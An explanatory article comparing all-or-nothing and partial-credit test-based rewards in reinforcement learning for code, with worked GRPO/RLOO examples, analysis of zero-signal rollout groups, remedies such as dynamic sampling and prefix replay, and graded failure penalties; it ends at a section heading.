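# Pass/Fail and Partial-Credit Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Code

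## How is a program scored by its tests during training?

Reinforcement learning for code trains language models to write working programs. The model writes several programs for the same problem, a computer runs each one on a set of tests, and a scoring rule turns the results into a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make programs with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to read the programs or write a reference solution for each problem. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a standard recipe for improving language models on code.

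Many programs pass only some of their tests, and these can be scored in two ways. An all-or-nothing rule gives a program 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. A partial-credit rule gives some failing programs more than others, most simply in proportion to the number of tests they pass. The choice of rule determines which wrong programs, if any, training makes more likely. Researchers disagree about which rule works better.

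### One training step

A training step begins with a batch of problems. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) use 64 contest problems per step and have the model write 16 answers to each, or 1,024 in all. Each answer is called a rollout, and the answers to the same problem in one step form a rollout group. The answers differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its probabilities. A rollout usually contains the model's reasoning as well as the finished program, and in this paper it can be up to 255,000 tokens long.

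Each problem comes with a suite of tests, and the program passes or fails each one. Programming contests have long used the same procedure, which *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications* (Wasik, Antczak and colleagues, 2016) divides into submission, assessment and scoring. The system compiles the program if the language requires it, then runs it on every test and checks whether it finished without an error, stayed within its time and memory limits, and produced an output that the problem's rules allow. All of this happens in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes a sandbox built to stop untrusted programs from altering the host computer or sending data out of it.

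Very different programs can do the same job, so a program's textual similarity to a stored solution is an unreliable measure of correctness, though it takes less computation than running tests. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) checked how well BLEU, a measure of textual overlap, tracks correctness on a benchmark of 10,000 programming problems. On the harder problems, the smallest model they compared had a slightly higher BLEU score than a much larger one that passed more tests.

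As an example, take a problem whose input is a list of whole numbers and whose answer is the largest sum of any unbroken stretch of the list, with at least one number in it. The suite has ten tests, and the model writes four programs:

- Program A uses a fast, correct method and passes all 10 tests.
- Program B uses the same method but starts its record of the best sum at zero, so it prints 0 when every number is negative. Two tests are of that kind, and it passes 8.
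- Program C adds up every possible stretch in turn. Its answers are right, but it runs out of time on the two longest lists and passes 8.
- Program D adds up the whole list. That is the right answer only in the two tests without negative numbers, so it passes 2.

Program A is a full-pass program. The other three are partial-pass programs, and all three are wrong.

### The two basic rewards

The pass-rate reward is the number of tests passed divided by the number of tests in the suite:

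$$R_{\text{pass}}(x,y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k(y)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ the program and $K$ the number of tests in the suite for $x$. The term $s_k(y)$ equals 1 if the program passes test number $k$ and 0 if it fails. The binary reward uses the same test results but multiplies them:

$$R_{\text{bin}}(x,y)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}s_k(y)$$

A single failed test makes the product of the test results 0, so the binary reward is 1 only if the program passes every test. A system using binary rewards can therefore stop testing at the first failure, while computing the pass rate requires a result for every test.

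Programs A to D receive binary rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and pass-rate rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. Partial-credit schemes can also give harder tests more weight or score a crash lower than a wrong answer.

### From rewards to advantages

The algorithm still has to decide which programs to make more likely. In its simplest form the update for one problem is

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,(A_1g_1+A_2g_2+\dots+A_Ng_N)$$

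where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the model's parameters, $\eta$ is a small step size and $N$ is the number of rollouts in the group. The term $g_i$ is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to rollout $i$, which is the direction in which a change of parameters raises that probability fastest. The factor $A_i$ is the advantage: how much better or worse a rollout's reward is than that of its group. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero contributes nothing.

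Raw rewards would work poorly in place of $A_i$. Under the pass-rate reward, for example, training would push up the probability of all four programs, even D. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward on this problem. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second model to make this estimate, typically one about as large as the first. Two newer algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, instead compute it from the group's rewards.

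GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. Its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+\varepsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group, $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. When a single reward arrives at the end, every token of the rollout gets the same advantage. In program B, then, the faulty first line and the correct lines after it receive the same push. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the probabilities, and the original version penalises drift away from a reference model, a penalty that Ficek and colleagues leave out.

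RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, compares each rollout only with the others:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

The sum runs over every rollout $j$ in the group except $i$. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), which made the case for RLOO in language-model training, stresses that this baseline is unbiased. Because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, raising some must lower others, and a baseline that does not depend on the rollout in question has an average effect of zero on the update. It removes random variation without changing the average direction of training.

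The two formulas are closer than they look. A little algebra shows that the RLOO advantage equals $\frac{N}{N-1}(r_i-\mu)$, so RLOO and GRPO always agree on the sign of an advantage and on the proportions within a group. They differ in how strongly one group counts against another. For the four programs, the binary rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, and the pass rates have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.3:

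| Program | Tests passed | Binary reward | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage | Pass-rate reward | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| B | 8 | 0 | -0.58 | -0.33 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| C | 8 | 0 | -0.58 | -0.33 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| D | 2 | 0 | -0.58 | -0.33 | 0.2 | -1.67 | -0.67 |

With binary rewards, training makes A more likely and the three wrong programs less likely by the same amount. With pass-rate rewards, training makes A, B and C more likely, with A gaining the most, and only D less likely. A binary reward can never give a wrong program a positive advantage, because the program's reward of 0 cannot exceed the group's mean, so its advantage is at most zero. With pass-rate rewards, any wrong program whose pass rate is above the group's mean has a positive advantage.

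B's advantage therefore depends on the rewards of the other programs in its group. If D had also passed 8 tests, the mean would have risen to 0.85, and B and C would have fallen below it. The GRPO advantages would then have been 1.73 for the best program and -0.58 for each of the other three, the same as under the binary reward, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size whenever a group has only two distinct rewards.

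That division can also magnify small differences. Suppose three programs pass 8 tests and a fourth passes 7, so all four are wrong. GRPO gives the three an advantage of 0.58 and the fourth -1.73, while the RLOO values are 0.03 and -0.10. With binary rewards, the division gives more weight to rare successes. If only one of 16 rollouts passes every test, its GRPO advantage is about 3.9, but if eight pass, each has an advantage of 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this normalisation favours problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Some researchers have proposed dropping the division for that reason, though doing so weakens the signal from hard problems with only a few correct answers.

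### What the training is meant to improve

Researchers usually judge the trained model by pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes all tests. The standard estimate, from Chen and colleagues, uses a larger sample of $n$ programs per problem:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $c$ is the number of the $n$ programs that pass every test, and $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ programs out of $n$. The fraction is the share of such choices that contain no correct program. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems. For programs A to D, $n=4$ and $c=1$, so pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@2 is 0.5. The tempting shortcut of computing $1-(1-0.25)^2$ gives 0.44, which is too low.

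Only programs that pass every test count towards pass@k. The average binary reward of a group is an estimate of pass@1 (0.25 in the example), so training on binary rewards directly targets pass@1 on the training problems. Training on pass rates targets the average share of tests passed, which is 0.7 for the same four programs, in the hope that pass@1 will rise with it.

Hendrycks and colleagues used both measures for evaluation in 2021, calling them "strict accuracy" and "test case average". The strongest model they tested passed about 10% of the tests on average but solved only about 1% of the problems. They kept the test case average because strict accuracy could hide real improvement in weak models, but they expected that later work might drop it once models were good enough. Chen and colleagues avoided it from the start. *ReCUBE* (2026), a benchmark for code that must fit into an existing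 project, still reports both scores, on the ground that each of its tests exercises a separate use of the code. That is a fair reason when tests are independent, but in the example they are not, because B fails two tests through one mistake.

### Two contest traditions

Programming contests faced the same choice long before it arose in training language models, and the two best-known contests chose differently. The binary reward follows the tradition of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), in which university students compete in teams of three. The ICPC counts a problem as solved only if a program passes all the hidden tests. A team whose program is rejected learns the kind of failure (compilation error, run-time error, time limit exceeded or wrong answer) but earns no credit for the parts that worked. Teams are ranked by the number of problems solved and then by time,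 with 20 penalty minutes for most rejected attempts at a problem that they later solve. B and C would both earn nothing, B for a wrong answer and C for exceeding the time limit.

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for individual secondary-school pupils, awards partial scores. Each task is worth up to 100 points, split among subtasks that typically set different limits on the input. The 2026 rules are stricter than a pass-rate reward because, unless a task states otherwise, a program's score on a subtask is its lowest score on any of the subtask's tests. A program that fails one test therefore gets no points for that subtask.

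Suppose the ten tests were split into two subtasks, one with five short lists worth 40 points and one with five long lists worth 60, and each included an all-negative list. Program A would earn 100 points. Program C, correct but slow, would earn the 40 points for short lists. Program B fails on all-negative lists, so it would earn nothing, even though it passes as many tests as C and needs only a one-line repair. Unlike the pass rate, which counts every passed test, IOI points reward a complete solution to an easier version of the problem.

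IOI contestants can also submit up to 50 programs per task, and the contest keeps the best score for each subtask, so points from different programs add up. In the training step described above, each rollout is scored on its own. A larger difference is that a training reward changes what the model will write next, while a contest score ranks people on finished work.

### What is in dispute

The argument for partial credit concerns groups in which no program passes every test. If a second program like D replaces A, the four programs pass 8, 8, 2 and 2 tests, and all their binary rewards and advantages are 0. The model learns nothing from such a zero-signal group, so the computing time spent on it is wasted. With pass rates as rewards, GRPO gives advantages of 1, 1, -1 and -1. Li and colleagues say this lack of signal is why several recent projects adopted the pass rate, including PRIME, a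 2025 training method that used the plain fraction of tests passed in its coding experiments.

Few dispute that partial credit gives a denser signal, but its quality is in question. B and C earn the same reward and are reinforced equally, even though B's approach is one line away from correct and C's cannot pass all the tests however carefully the model writes it. A supporter of partial credit can reply that C, unlike D, is at least based on a correct reading of the problem, which a model needs before it can find the fast method. The disagreement depends on the empirical question of whether a model that shifts towards programs passing more tests also shifts towards programs passing all of them.

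## How often does all-or-nothing scoring leave nothing to learn from, and can partial credit fill the gap?

Under a binary reward, a rollout group changes the model only if at least one of its programs passes every test and at least one does not. How often a group fails to meet this condition depends on its size and on the model's chance of solving the problem.

### The probability of a zero-signal group

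Let $p$ be the probability that a single rollout passes every test, and let the group contain $N$ rollouts. The model samples them independently, so all of them succeed with probability $p^N$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. Every other outcome mixes successes and failures. The probability that the group has no signal is therefore

$$P(\text{zero signal})=p^N+(1-p)^N$$

| Chance of solving the problem, $p$ | $N=8$ | $N=16$ | $N=64$ |
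|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 0.05 | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 0.25 | 10.0% | 1.0% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

When a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, all the attempts in a group of 16 fail 85% of the time, leaving nothing to learn from. At a 5% success rate, this happens 44% of the time. Larger groups help a great deal when the success rate is 5%, but hardly at all when it is 0.1%.

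The formula gives the same value for $p$ and $1-p$, so a problem the model solves 99% of the time is as unproductive as one it solves 1% of the time. If all 16 programs pass, their rewards are equal and every advantage is 0. Such groups become more common as the model improves. In *DAPO*, a paper on training models for mathematics, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the share of problems on which every sampled answer was correct grew throughout training. As that share grows, fewer groups in each batch contribute to the update, which becomes noisier.

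The loss matters more for hard problems, where every program in a group fails, than for easy ones, where every program passes and the model has little left to learn. Partial credit can help only with the failures, because programs that pass every test also have equal pass rates. Even among failures, it helps only if the pass rates differ. If all 16 rollouts for the largest-sum problem made program B's mistake, each would earn 0.8 and the group would still have no signal. Partial credit does not remove the signal from any group that a binary reward could have used, since a mixed group contains one program with a reward of 1 and another with less.

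A model's average success rate is a poor guide to how many groups will be zero-signal. If a model always solves half of the training problems and never solves the other half, its average is 50%, but every group is zero-signal.

### Measured shares

In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the share of rollout groups with no signal while training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on about 7,400 contest problems. Each training step used 32 problems, with a group of 10 rollouts for each. They measured a version in which a rollout could contain up to four attempts, and the model saw the results of running its code between attempts. With a binary reward, typically 60–70% of the groups had no signal. With VeRPO, their partial-credit method, which gives more weight to tests that few programs pass, the share stayed below 25% for most of training and kept falling.

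If all the problems were equally hard, a share of 60–70% in groups of ten would require a success probability of about 4% (or 96%) on each. More likely, the model nearly always solves many of the problems and almost never solves many others.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, found a similar gap when training agents to repair faults in existing Python projects, with eight rollouts per fault. Averaged over training, 47.9% of groups had non-zero advantages under a binary reward, compared with 75.1% under their own form of partial credit. Part of this gap could come from the models, since models trained with different rewards soon write different programs. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues scored the code changes from the partial-credit run under both rules. The shares were 48.07% with the binary reward and 75.02% with partial credit, so nearly all of the difference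 comes from the scoring. About a quarter of the groups had no signal under either rule.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, also trained on this collection of repair tasks with a binary reward. On average, 25.9 of the 64 groups in a batch were usable for a model with 14 billion parameters and 30.9 for one with 32 billion, so 60% and 52% of the groups had no signal. In a mathematics run with a smaller model, 51% had no signal, even though the researchers had first removed the problems that this model solved at least three times in four.

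Losing half to two-thirds of the groups is a large waste, since generating rollouts is usually the most compute-intensive part of training. But a reward that provides a signal in more groups doesn't always produce a better model. Wang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both also tried using the plain pass rate as the reward. It too gave a signal in more groups, but the contest model ended up weaker than with a binary reward, and the repair agent's performance collapsed early in training. A fair assessment of partial credit also has to compare it with methods that reduce the waste while keeping the binary reward.

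### Discarding and resampling

The best-known of these methods is dynamic sampling, which Yu and colleagues introduced under that name. The trainer generates a group of answers for each problem in a batch, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, and draws new problems until the batch is full. Every group in the update then provides a learning signal, and the number of groups per update stays constant.

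The method requires extra rollouts. If a share $p_0$ of the problems produces no correct answer, filling the batch takes $1/(1-p_0)$ times as many problems on average, according to *Train Less, Learn More* (2026). The same formula applies to the total share of zero-signal groups, so at the 60–70% that Wang and colleagues measured, a full batch would need 2.5 to 3.3 times as many rollouts.

Reported sampling overhead is in that range or above it. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that training curves for dynamic sampling usually count only the updates, and gives five rounds of sampling per update as an example. In a small mathematics experiment on one GPU, *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) used 0.63 million rollouts with dynamic sampling and 0.15 million without it, with average scores of 54.0 and 46.5 respectively. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which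 trains models to write database queries and rewards correct results, draws 12 candidate problems for each place in the batch and generates 16 answers to each, or 192 answers for every group it needs. It filters them before the trainer computes the probabilities needed for the update, which saves computation in the learning phase but not in generation.

Yu and colleagues nevertheless report that dynamic sampling hardly changed their total training time. In a system that generates a whole batch before each update, the slowest answers determine how long generation takes, so additional short ones may add little time if the hardware has spare capacity while the slowest finish. If the hardware is already fully occupied, generating two or three times as many rollouts will take correspondingly longer. With dynamic sampling, the model also needed fewer updates to reach the same score. When they added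 it as the last of several changes, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 42% to 50%.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that with a fixed group size, dynamic sampling narrows training to problems of medium difficulty. By the formula above, a group of 16 is discarded 85% of the time on a problem with a 1% success rate but almost never on one with a 50% success rate, so the hardest problems are still largely missing even though the batch is full.

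*Reinforce-Ada* instead gives hard problems more rollouts. Going from 16 to 64 would reduce the chance of no signal at $p=0.01$ from 85% to 53%. One could also continue sampling a single problem until it has produced at least one success and one failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* derives the expected number of rollouts for this:

$$E[n]=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-1$$

The first rollout succeeds with probability $p$, after which it takes an average of $1/(1-p)$ more rollouts to get a failure. It fails with probability $1-p$, after which it takes an average of $1/p$ more to get a success. Weighting these two waits by their probabilities and adding one for the first rollout gives the formula. The expected total is 3 rollouts at $p=0.5$, about 20 at $p=0.05$ and 100 at $p=0.01$, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

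A variant that takes less compute stores the model's correct answers from earlier in training. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples answers in stages and stops once a correct one appears. If every answer is still wrong after the last stage, it replaces one of them with a stored correct answer to the same problem, if there is one.

### Choosing problems in advance

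A trainer can avoid generating groups with no learning signal by predicting which problems are neither too easy nor too hard. It can base the prediction on the model's record on each problem or on a separate estimate of difficulty. *LEEPS* (2026) selects problems before any rollout and generates no extra rollouts to do so. It tries to keep the share of groups with a signal high, while deliberately including some problems whose usefulness is still uncertain.

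*ThinkPrior* (2026) estimates problem difficulty before training has produced any record to use. This takes a fixed number of generations for each problem in the collection, but later training runs can reuse the results. Its selector also works with dynamic sampling. The trainer draws candidates only from the most promising problems, so it discards fewer groups.

Using old rollouts to predict which problems will be useful takes little compute, but the predictions can miss changes in the model. A problem that was too hard last week may be within reach today. Nomand and colleagues found that a predictive method reached an average score of 53.1 with 0.15 million rollouts, while dynamic sampling reached 54.0 with about four times as many. They report that the predictive method's selection became less accurate as the model changed. Their own method generates a few rollouts per problem and abandons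 the problem if they all get the same score, which took 22% fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling. They tested models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics and planning tasks, so the numbers are only a rough guide to what a large code model would save.

### Steering groups towards 50% success

The methods above leave each problem as difficult as it was. Zhu and colleagues change the difficulty by letting the model start partway through an earlier attempt.

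Under a binary reward, the signal is strongest when the success rate $p$ is 0.5. A group of $N$ rollouts is usable only if it contains both a success and a failure, which happens with probability $1-p^N-(1-p)^N$. The derivative of this probability, $N(1-p)^{N-1}-Np^{N-1}$, is zero only at $p=0.5$, and the second derivative is negative, so this is the maximum. Counting the pairs of one success and one failure in a group gives the same target. A group with $k$ successes has $k(N-k)$ such pairs, so a group of eight has 16 pairs when four rollouts succeed but only 7 when one or seven do. The average squared RLOO advantage, $k(N-k)/(N-1)^2$, also peaks when half the rollouts succeed.

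The argument from squared advantages does not apply to GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. This gives every group that contains both successes and failures the same average squared advantage, whether it has one success or four. Zhu and colleagues switched that division off in their experiments. Their target of solving half the problems concerns the signal during training, and they do not claim that a finished model should solve only half.

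Their method, Prefix Sampling, uses groups of eight and works as follows:

- If no rollout or every rollout succeeds, the trainer discards the group.
- If one or two succeed, the trainer saves a successful attempt, replays its opening part and has the model continue from there in a new group. The head start raises the success rate.
- If six or seven succeed, the trainer does the same with a failed attempt, and the model has to recover from a bad start.
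- If three, four or five succeed, the trainer uses the group as it is.

A controller lengthens or shortens the replayed part whenever the new groups move away from 50%. The update leaves out the replayed tokens, so the model is rewarded or penalized only for what it has just written. In repair tasks, replaying means rerunning the saved actions in the project's environment, which restores the files and the history.

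In the mathematics run, 26.8% of the groups that started from a replayed opening had no signal, against 51.3% of the ordinary groups in the baseline run. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real faults in open-source Python projects, the 14-billion-parameter model matched the baseline's best score 2.01 times as fast (66 hours against 133), and the 32-billion-parameter model did so 1.55 times as fast (173 hours against 268).

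The gain in final quality is less clear. The smaller model's best score rose from 27.4% to 29.5%. The larger model's best score was 42.2%, slightly below the baseline's 42.6%, a difference the researchers consider within the variation between evaluations. They repeated the evaluations but not the training runs, so chance variation between runs may have affected these results.

The number of usable groups did not fully explain how fast the model learned. In tests on mathematics, replaying a fixed half of each saved attempt gave 85.1 usable groups per step, and training converged after 131 steps. The adjustable version had only 80.2 usable groups per step but converged after 110 steps, and its groups were closer to an even split between right and wrong answers. Helping only with the hard problems took 186 steps, compared with 211 for the baseline, so much of the benefit depended on also making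 easy problems harder. These results are a reason for caution with the partial-credit figures above, which count groups with a signal but do not measure how useful that signal is.

The method adds modest overhead, since the saved text takes up less than 17 megabytes and replaying an agent's actions is faster than having the model write them again. The environment must respond the same way each time, which tools with unpredictable results may not do. The more serious limit is that the method needs a successful attempt to replay, so it discards a group with no successes, just as dynamic sampling does.

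### When the model never succeeds

None of the remedies so far helps if the model cannot solve a problem at all. Resampling will never find a group with both passes and failures, prediction will correctly mark the problem as useless, and there is no success to store or replay. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied this case to test the view that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things it can already do sometimes.

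Their benchmark, DELTA, consists of artificial families of programming problems. One group of families adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 online game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for the solutions, so no model could have seen it before. Its two kinds of working parts are pullers, which remove a colour from the front of the tape and send the robot along a path that depends on that colour, and painters, which add a colour to the end. In the HAS family, the program has to accept tapes that contain a particular sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue, and reject the others.

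The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 742 problems and tested it on another 100. Before training, the model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each. Zero successes in 12,800 attempts make an average success rate above about 0.03% very unlikely, though success may still have been possible. Each training step used 48 problems with 16 rollouts per problem, or 768 programs.

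Sun and colleagues compared three rewards. With a binary reward from the start, training stalled, as the formula predicts. Using the pass rate as partial credit gave the model a signal to learn from, and the reward rose quickly. But it levelled off after about 100 steps, and fewer than 0.01% of the programs passed every test.

The third approach used the pass rate as the reward during a warm-up phase, then switched to the binary reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, the share of full-pass programs stayed below 1%. Then it rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved nearly all of the test problems. Sun and colleagues call this grokking, a term earlier research used for models that suddenly generalise long after memorising their training examples.

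The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain why the switch worked. At a full-pass rate of 0.01%, one program in 10,000 is correct, so a correct one turns up about once in 13 steps. When the reward is the pass rate, its signal is mixed with hundreds of others in that step, nearly all from differences between wrong programs. For example, a program that rejects every tape passes all the tests where rejection is the right answer. The binary reward removes those differences by giving every wrong program the same score. The correct program then gets the large advantage that GRPO gives to rare successes, and only its group has any effect in that step. Rare successes can then build on one another. However, this explanation came after the fact, and the experiment did not test it separately.

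The long plateau is a practical problem because many teams would have stopped training before it ended. A run of 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 H100 GPUs, so the 450-step plateau lasted about 32 hours, during which there was little sign in the success rate that the training would succeed.

### Shortening the wait, and other ways in

Sun and colleagues tried to make the jump happen earlier. In one variant, they stored successful answers and added at most three of them to the group when the same problem came up again. The jump came earlier, but the model then took longer to converge, probably because older versions of it had written the stored answers. In another variant, they also showed the model its failed tests and let it continue writing. The jump again came earlier, but training was less stable, and the model sometimes kept its wrong solution despite the feedback.

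Besides partial credit, training on easier problems first could also get the model out of the region without successes. The researchers trained the model on three easier Manufactoria families, then on an intermediate one, and finally on HAS. When the intermediate family was REGEX, in which programs recognise repeating colour patterns, the model went on to master HAS. When it was COMPR, in which programs read the colours as binary digits and compare numbers, the model's success rate stayed low. The two families are about equally difficult, but only REGEX requires the kind of pattern matching used in HAS. A sequence of easier problems can therefore replace the warm-up, but somebody has to find suitable ones, while the pass rate uses tests that already exist.

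The partial-credit warm-up did not always work. On PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family, the per-test pass rate rose a little and then levelled off, and no program passed every test at any point in training. Switching to a binary reward would therefore have given the model no successes to learn from. When no program passes every test, partial credit helps only if the programs it rewards most are close enough to a solution for the model to find one by chance.

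### How far the result extends

The same long plateau and sudden rise appeared in three further experiments. One trained Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different developer, on HAS. Another trained the original model on REGEX, where performance collapsed when training continued too long. The third used BouncingSim, a set of ordinary programming tasks about simulating balls that bounce inside moving or rotating polygons, and the share of full-pass programs jumped to about 70% near step 200.

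BouncingSim is weaker support for partial credit than it may seem, because the model could already solve a few of the easiest problems and Sun and colleagues used a binary reward from the start. Performance can evidently rise suddenly from rare successes alone. The partial-credit warm-up helps the model reach its first few successes when it has none.

A pass-rate warm-up may also help when successes exist but are scarce. On REGEX, where the model's initial success rate was low but not zero, the researchers compared binary training from scratch with 100 steps of pass-rate training followed by the binary reward. The run with the warm-up improved faster and more steadily, while the run without it sometimes got worse. This fits the formula, by which even a small rise in a low success rate leaves far fewer groups without a signal. But this was one comparison on one family, and the published settings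 list a single random seed, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The problem families also differ from the collections developers usually train on. All 742 training problems in HAS can be solved with much the same idea, so solving one helps a model solve the rest. In a large mixed collection, a hard problem comes up rarely and its solution may help with few others. Sun and colleagues make this point and estimate that each such problem can require hundreds or even thousands of training steps. Li and colleagues found no gain from a similar switch from the pass rate to a binary reward on ordinary contest problems.

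## Should a program that crashes score lower than one that gives wrong answers?

When every program in a group fails every test, all the pass rates are 0, so even a pass-rate reward gives no signal. The programs may still differ in how they failed, and a reward can use those differences. Several early systems scored a program that did not compile below one that crashed, and a crash below a wrong answer.

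A rollout can fail in five main ways:

- **No code.** The grader finds no program in the answer, for example because the model reached its length limit before finishing.
- **Compile or syntax error.** The program breaks the rules of the language and cannot start.
- **Runtime error.** The program starts but crashes, perhaps by reading past the end of a list.
- **Timeout.** The program does not finish within the time limit.
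- **Wrong answer.** The program finishes, but its output is incorrect or missing.

One program can crash on one test and give a wrong answer on another, so a scheme with a single score per program also needs a rule for which failure determines the score.

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, used logs of open models on APPS+, a cleaned-up version of the APPS benchmark, to estimate how common each type of failure is. About 60% of failures were wrong output, 25% no output, 8% timeouts, 5% crashes and 2% memory errors. These shares apparently cover only programs that could run, because they add up to 100% without syntax errors, even though one of the models wrote invalid code four times in five.

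### Four scores from 2022

Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, trained CodeT5, a model with 770 million parameters, using four rewards:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program does not compile | -1.0 |
| It stops with a runtime error | -0.6 |
| It runs but fails at least one test | -0.3 |
| It passes every test | +1.0 |

The number of tests passed does not affect the reward. In the largest-sum example, program B passes eight tests and program D passes two, but both would earn -0.3. The paper describes one slow program's timeout as a runtime error. If all timeouts count as runtime errors, program C, which is correct but slow, would earn -0.6, less than D, which adds up the whole list.

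Whether a score was negative mattered more in 2022 than it does under GRPO. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the reward multiplies the update, so a score of 0 leaves a wrong program's probability unchanged and a negative score lowers it. Le and colleagues found that raw rewards made training unstable, so they subtracted a baseline, which was the score of the program the model writes when it always picks its most probable next token. If that program does not compile, a sampled program with wrong answers gets -0.3 - (-1.0) = 0.7 and becomes more likely. They intended this because they wanted the model to learn from imperfect programs.

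Removing the baseline lowered pass@1 on APPS from 2.20% to 1.36%. But Le and colleagues did not test the four reward levels against a single score for all failures, so their results do not show whether scoring the types of failure differently helped.

Three later systems kept the four reward values but changed other parts of the method. PPOCoder (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023, *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*) added two measures of similarity to a reference solution, one for the program's grammatical structure and one for how values pass between its variables. It also penalised drift from the original model. The reward adds both similarity scores, each between 0 and 1, without weighting them. Leaving the drift penalty aside, a wrong program that scores 0.9 on both gets -0.3 + 1.8 = 1.5, while a correct program that solves the problem differently and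 scores 0.2 on both gets 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. On APPS, PPOCoder reached a pass@1 of 1.74%, against 1.71% for CodeRL.

*RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) added a penalty on the faulty line, where the error message identifies one, and a third term equal to -0.3 plus 1.3 times the pass rate. Supervised training alone gave a pass@1 of 1.30% on APPS. Adding the four scores raised it to 1.37%, then the line penalties raised it to 1.41% and the pass-rate term to 1.45%. APPS has 5,000 test problems, so the gain from the four scores amounts to three or four problems. Changing only the randomness of sampling during training moved the result from 1.34% to 1.45%, nearly as much as all three rewards together. Varying the line penalty from -0.1 to -0.5 made little difference, with results between 1.36% and 1.40% and no clear trend.

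*StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) changes the training procedure but not the reward. It first gives the model most of a reference solution to complete, then provides less of it as training goes on. It also excludes from the update any code that the tests didn't execute. In a comparison on one 6.7-billion-parameter model, which scored 29.2% on APPS+ before further training, ordinary PPO reached 31.7%, PPOCoder 32.1%, RLTF 32.7% and StepCoder 36.1%. The more elaborate rewards in PPOCoder and RLTF thus improved on ordinary PPO by at most one percentage point, while StepCoder's easier starting points and more precise updates improved on it by 4.4.

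### When a penalty changes nothing

With a binary reward, scoring failures -1 instead of 0 to punish the model for them has no effect under GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, uses an example with four attempts that score 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1, -1, -1 and 1. If the failures score -1, the mean becomes 0 and the standard deviation 1, so the advantages are the same.

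The same holds for any two values, as long as success scores higher. Replace every reward $r_i$ by $ar_i+b$, where $a$ is positive. The mean becomes $a\mu+b$ and the standard deviation $a\sigma$, so, ignoring the tiny constant $\varepsilon$,

$$\frac{(ar_i+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Changing the rewards from 0 and 1 to -1 and 1 replaces each reward $r$ with $ar+b$, where $a=2$ and $b=-1$. In a group of $N$ rollouts with $m$ successes, every success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(N-m)/m}$ and every failure has an advantage of $-\sqrt{m/(N-m)}$, whatever the two rewards were.

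Under RLOO, the wider gap doubles every advantage, from 0.67 and -0.67 to 1.33 and -1.33 in the example. The direction of the update stays the same, so the effect is like using a larger step size.

A penalty for crashes or missing code therefore changes GRPO's advantages only if it makes some failures score lower than others, creating a third reward level. *Learning from Failures* (2026) describes the lack of distinction between failures as a limitation of GRPO with binary rewards.

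### Reinforcing the best failure

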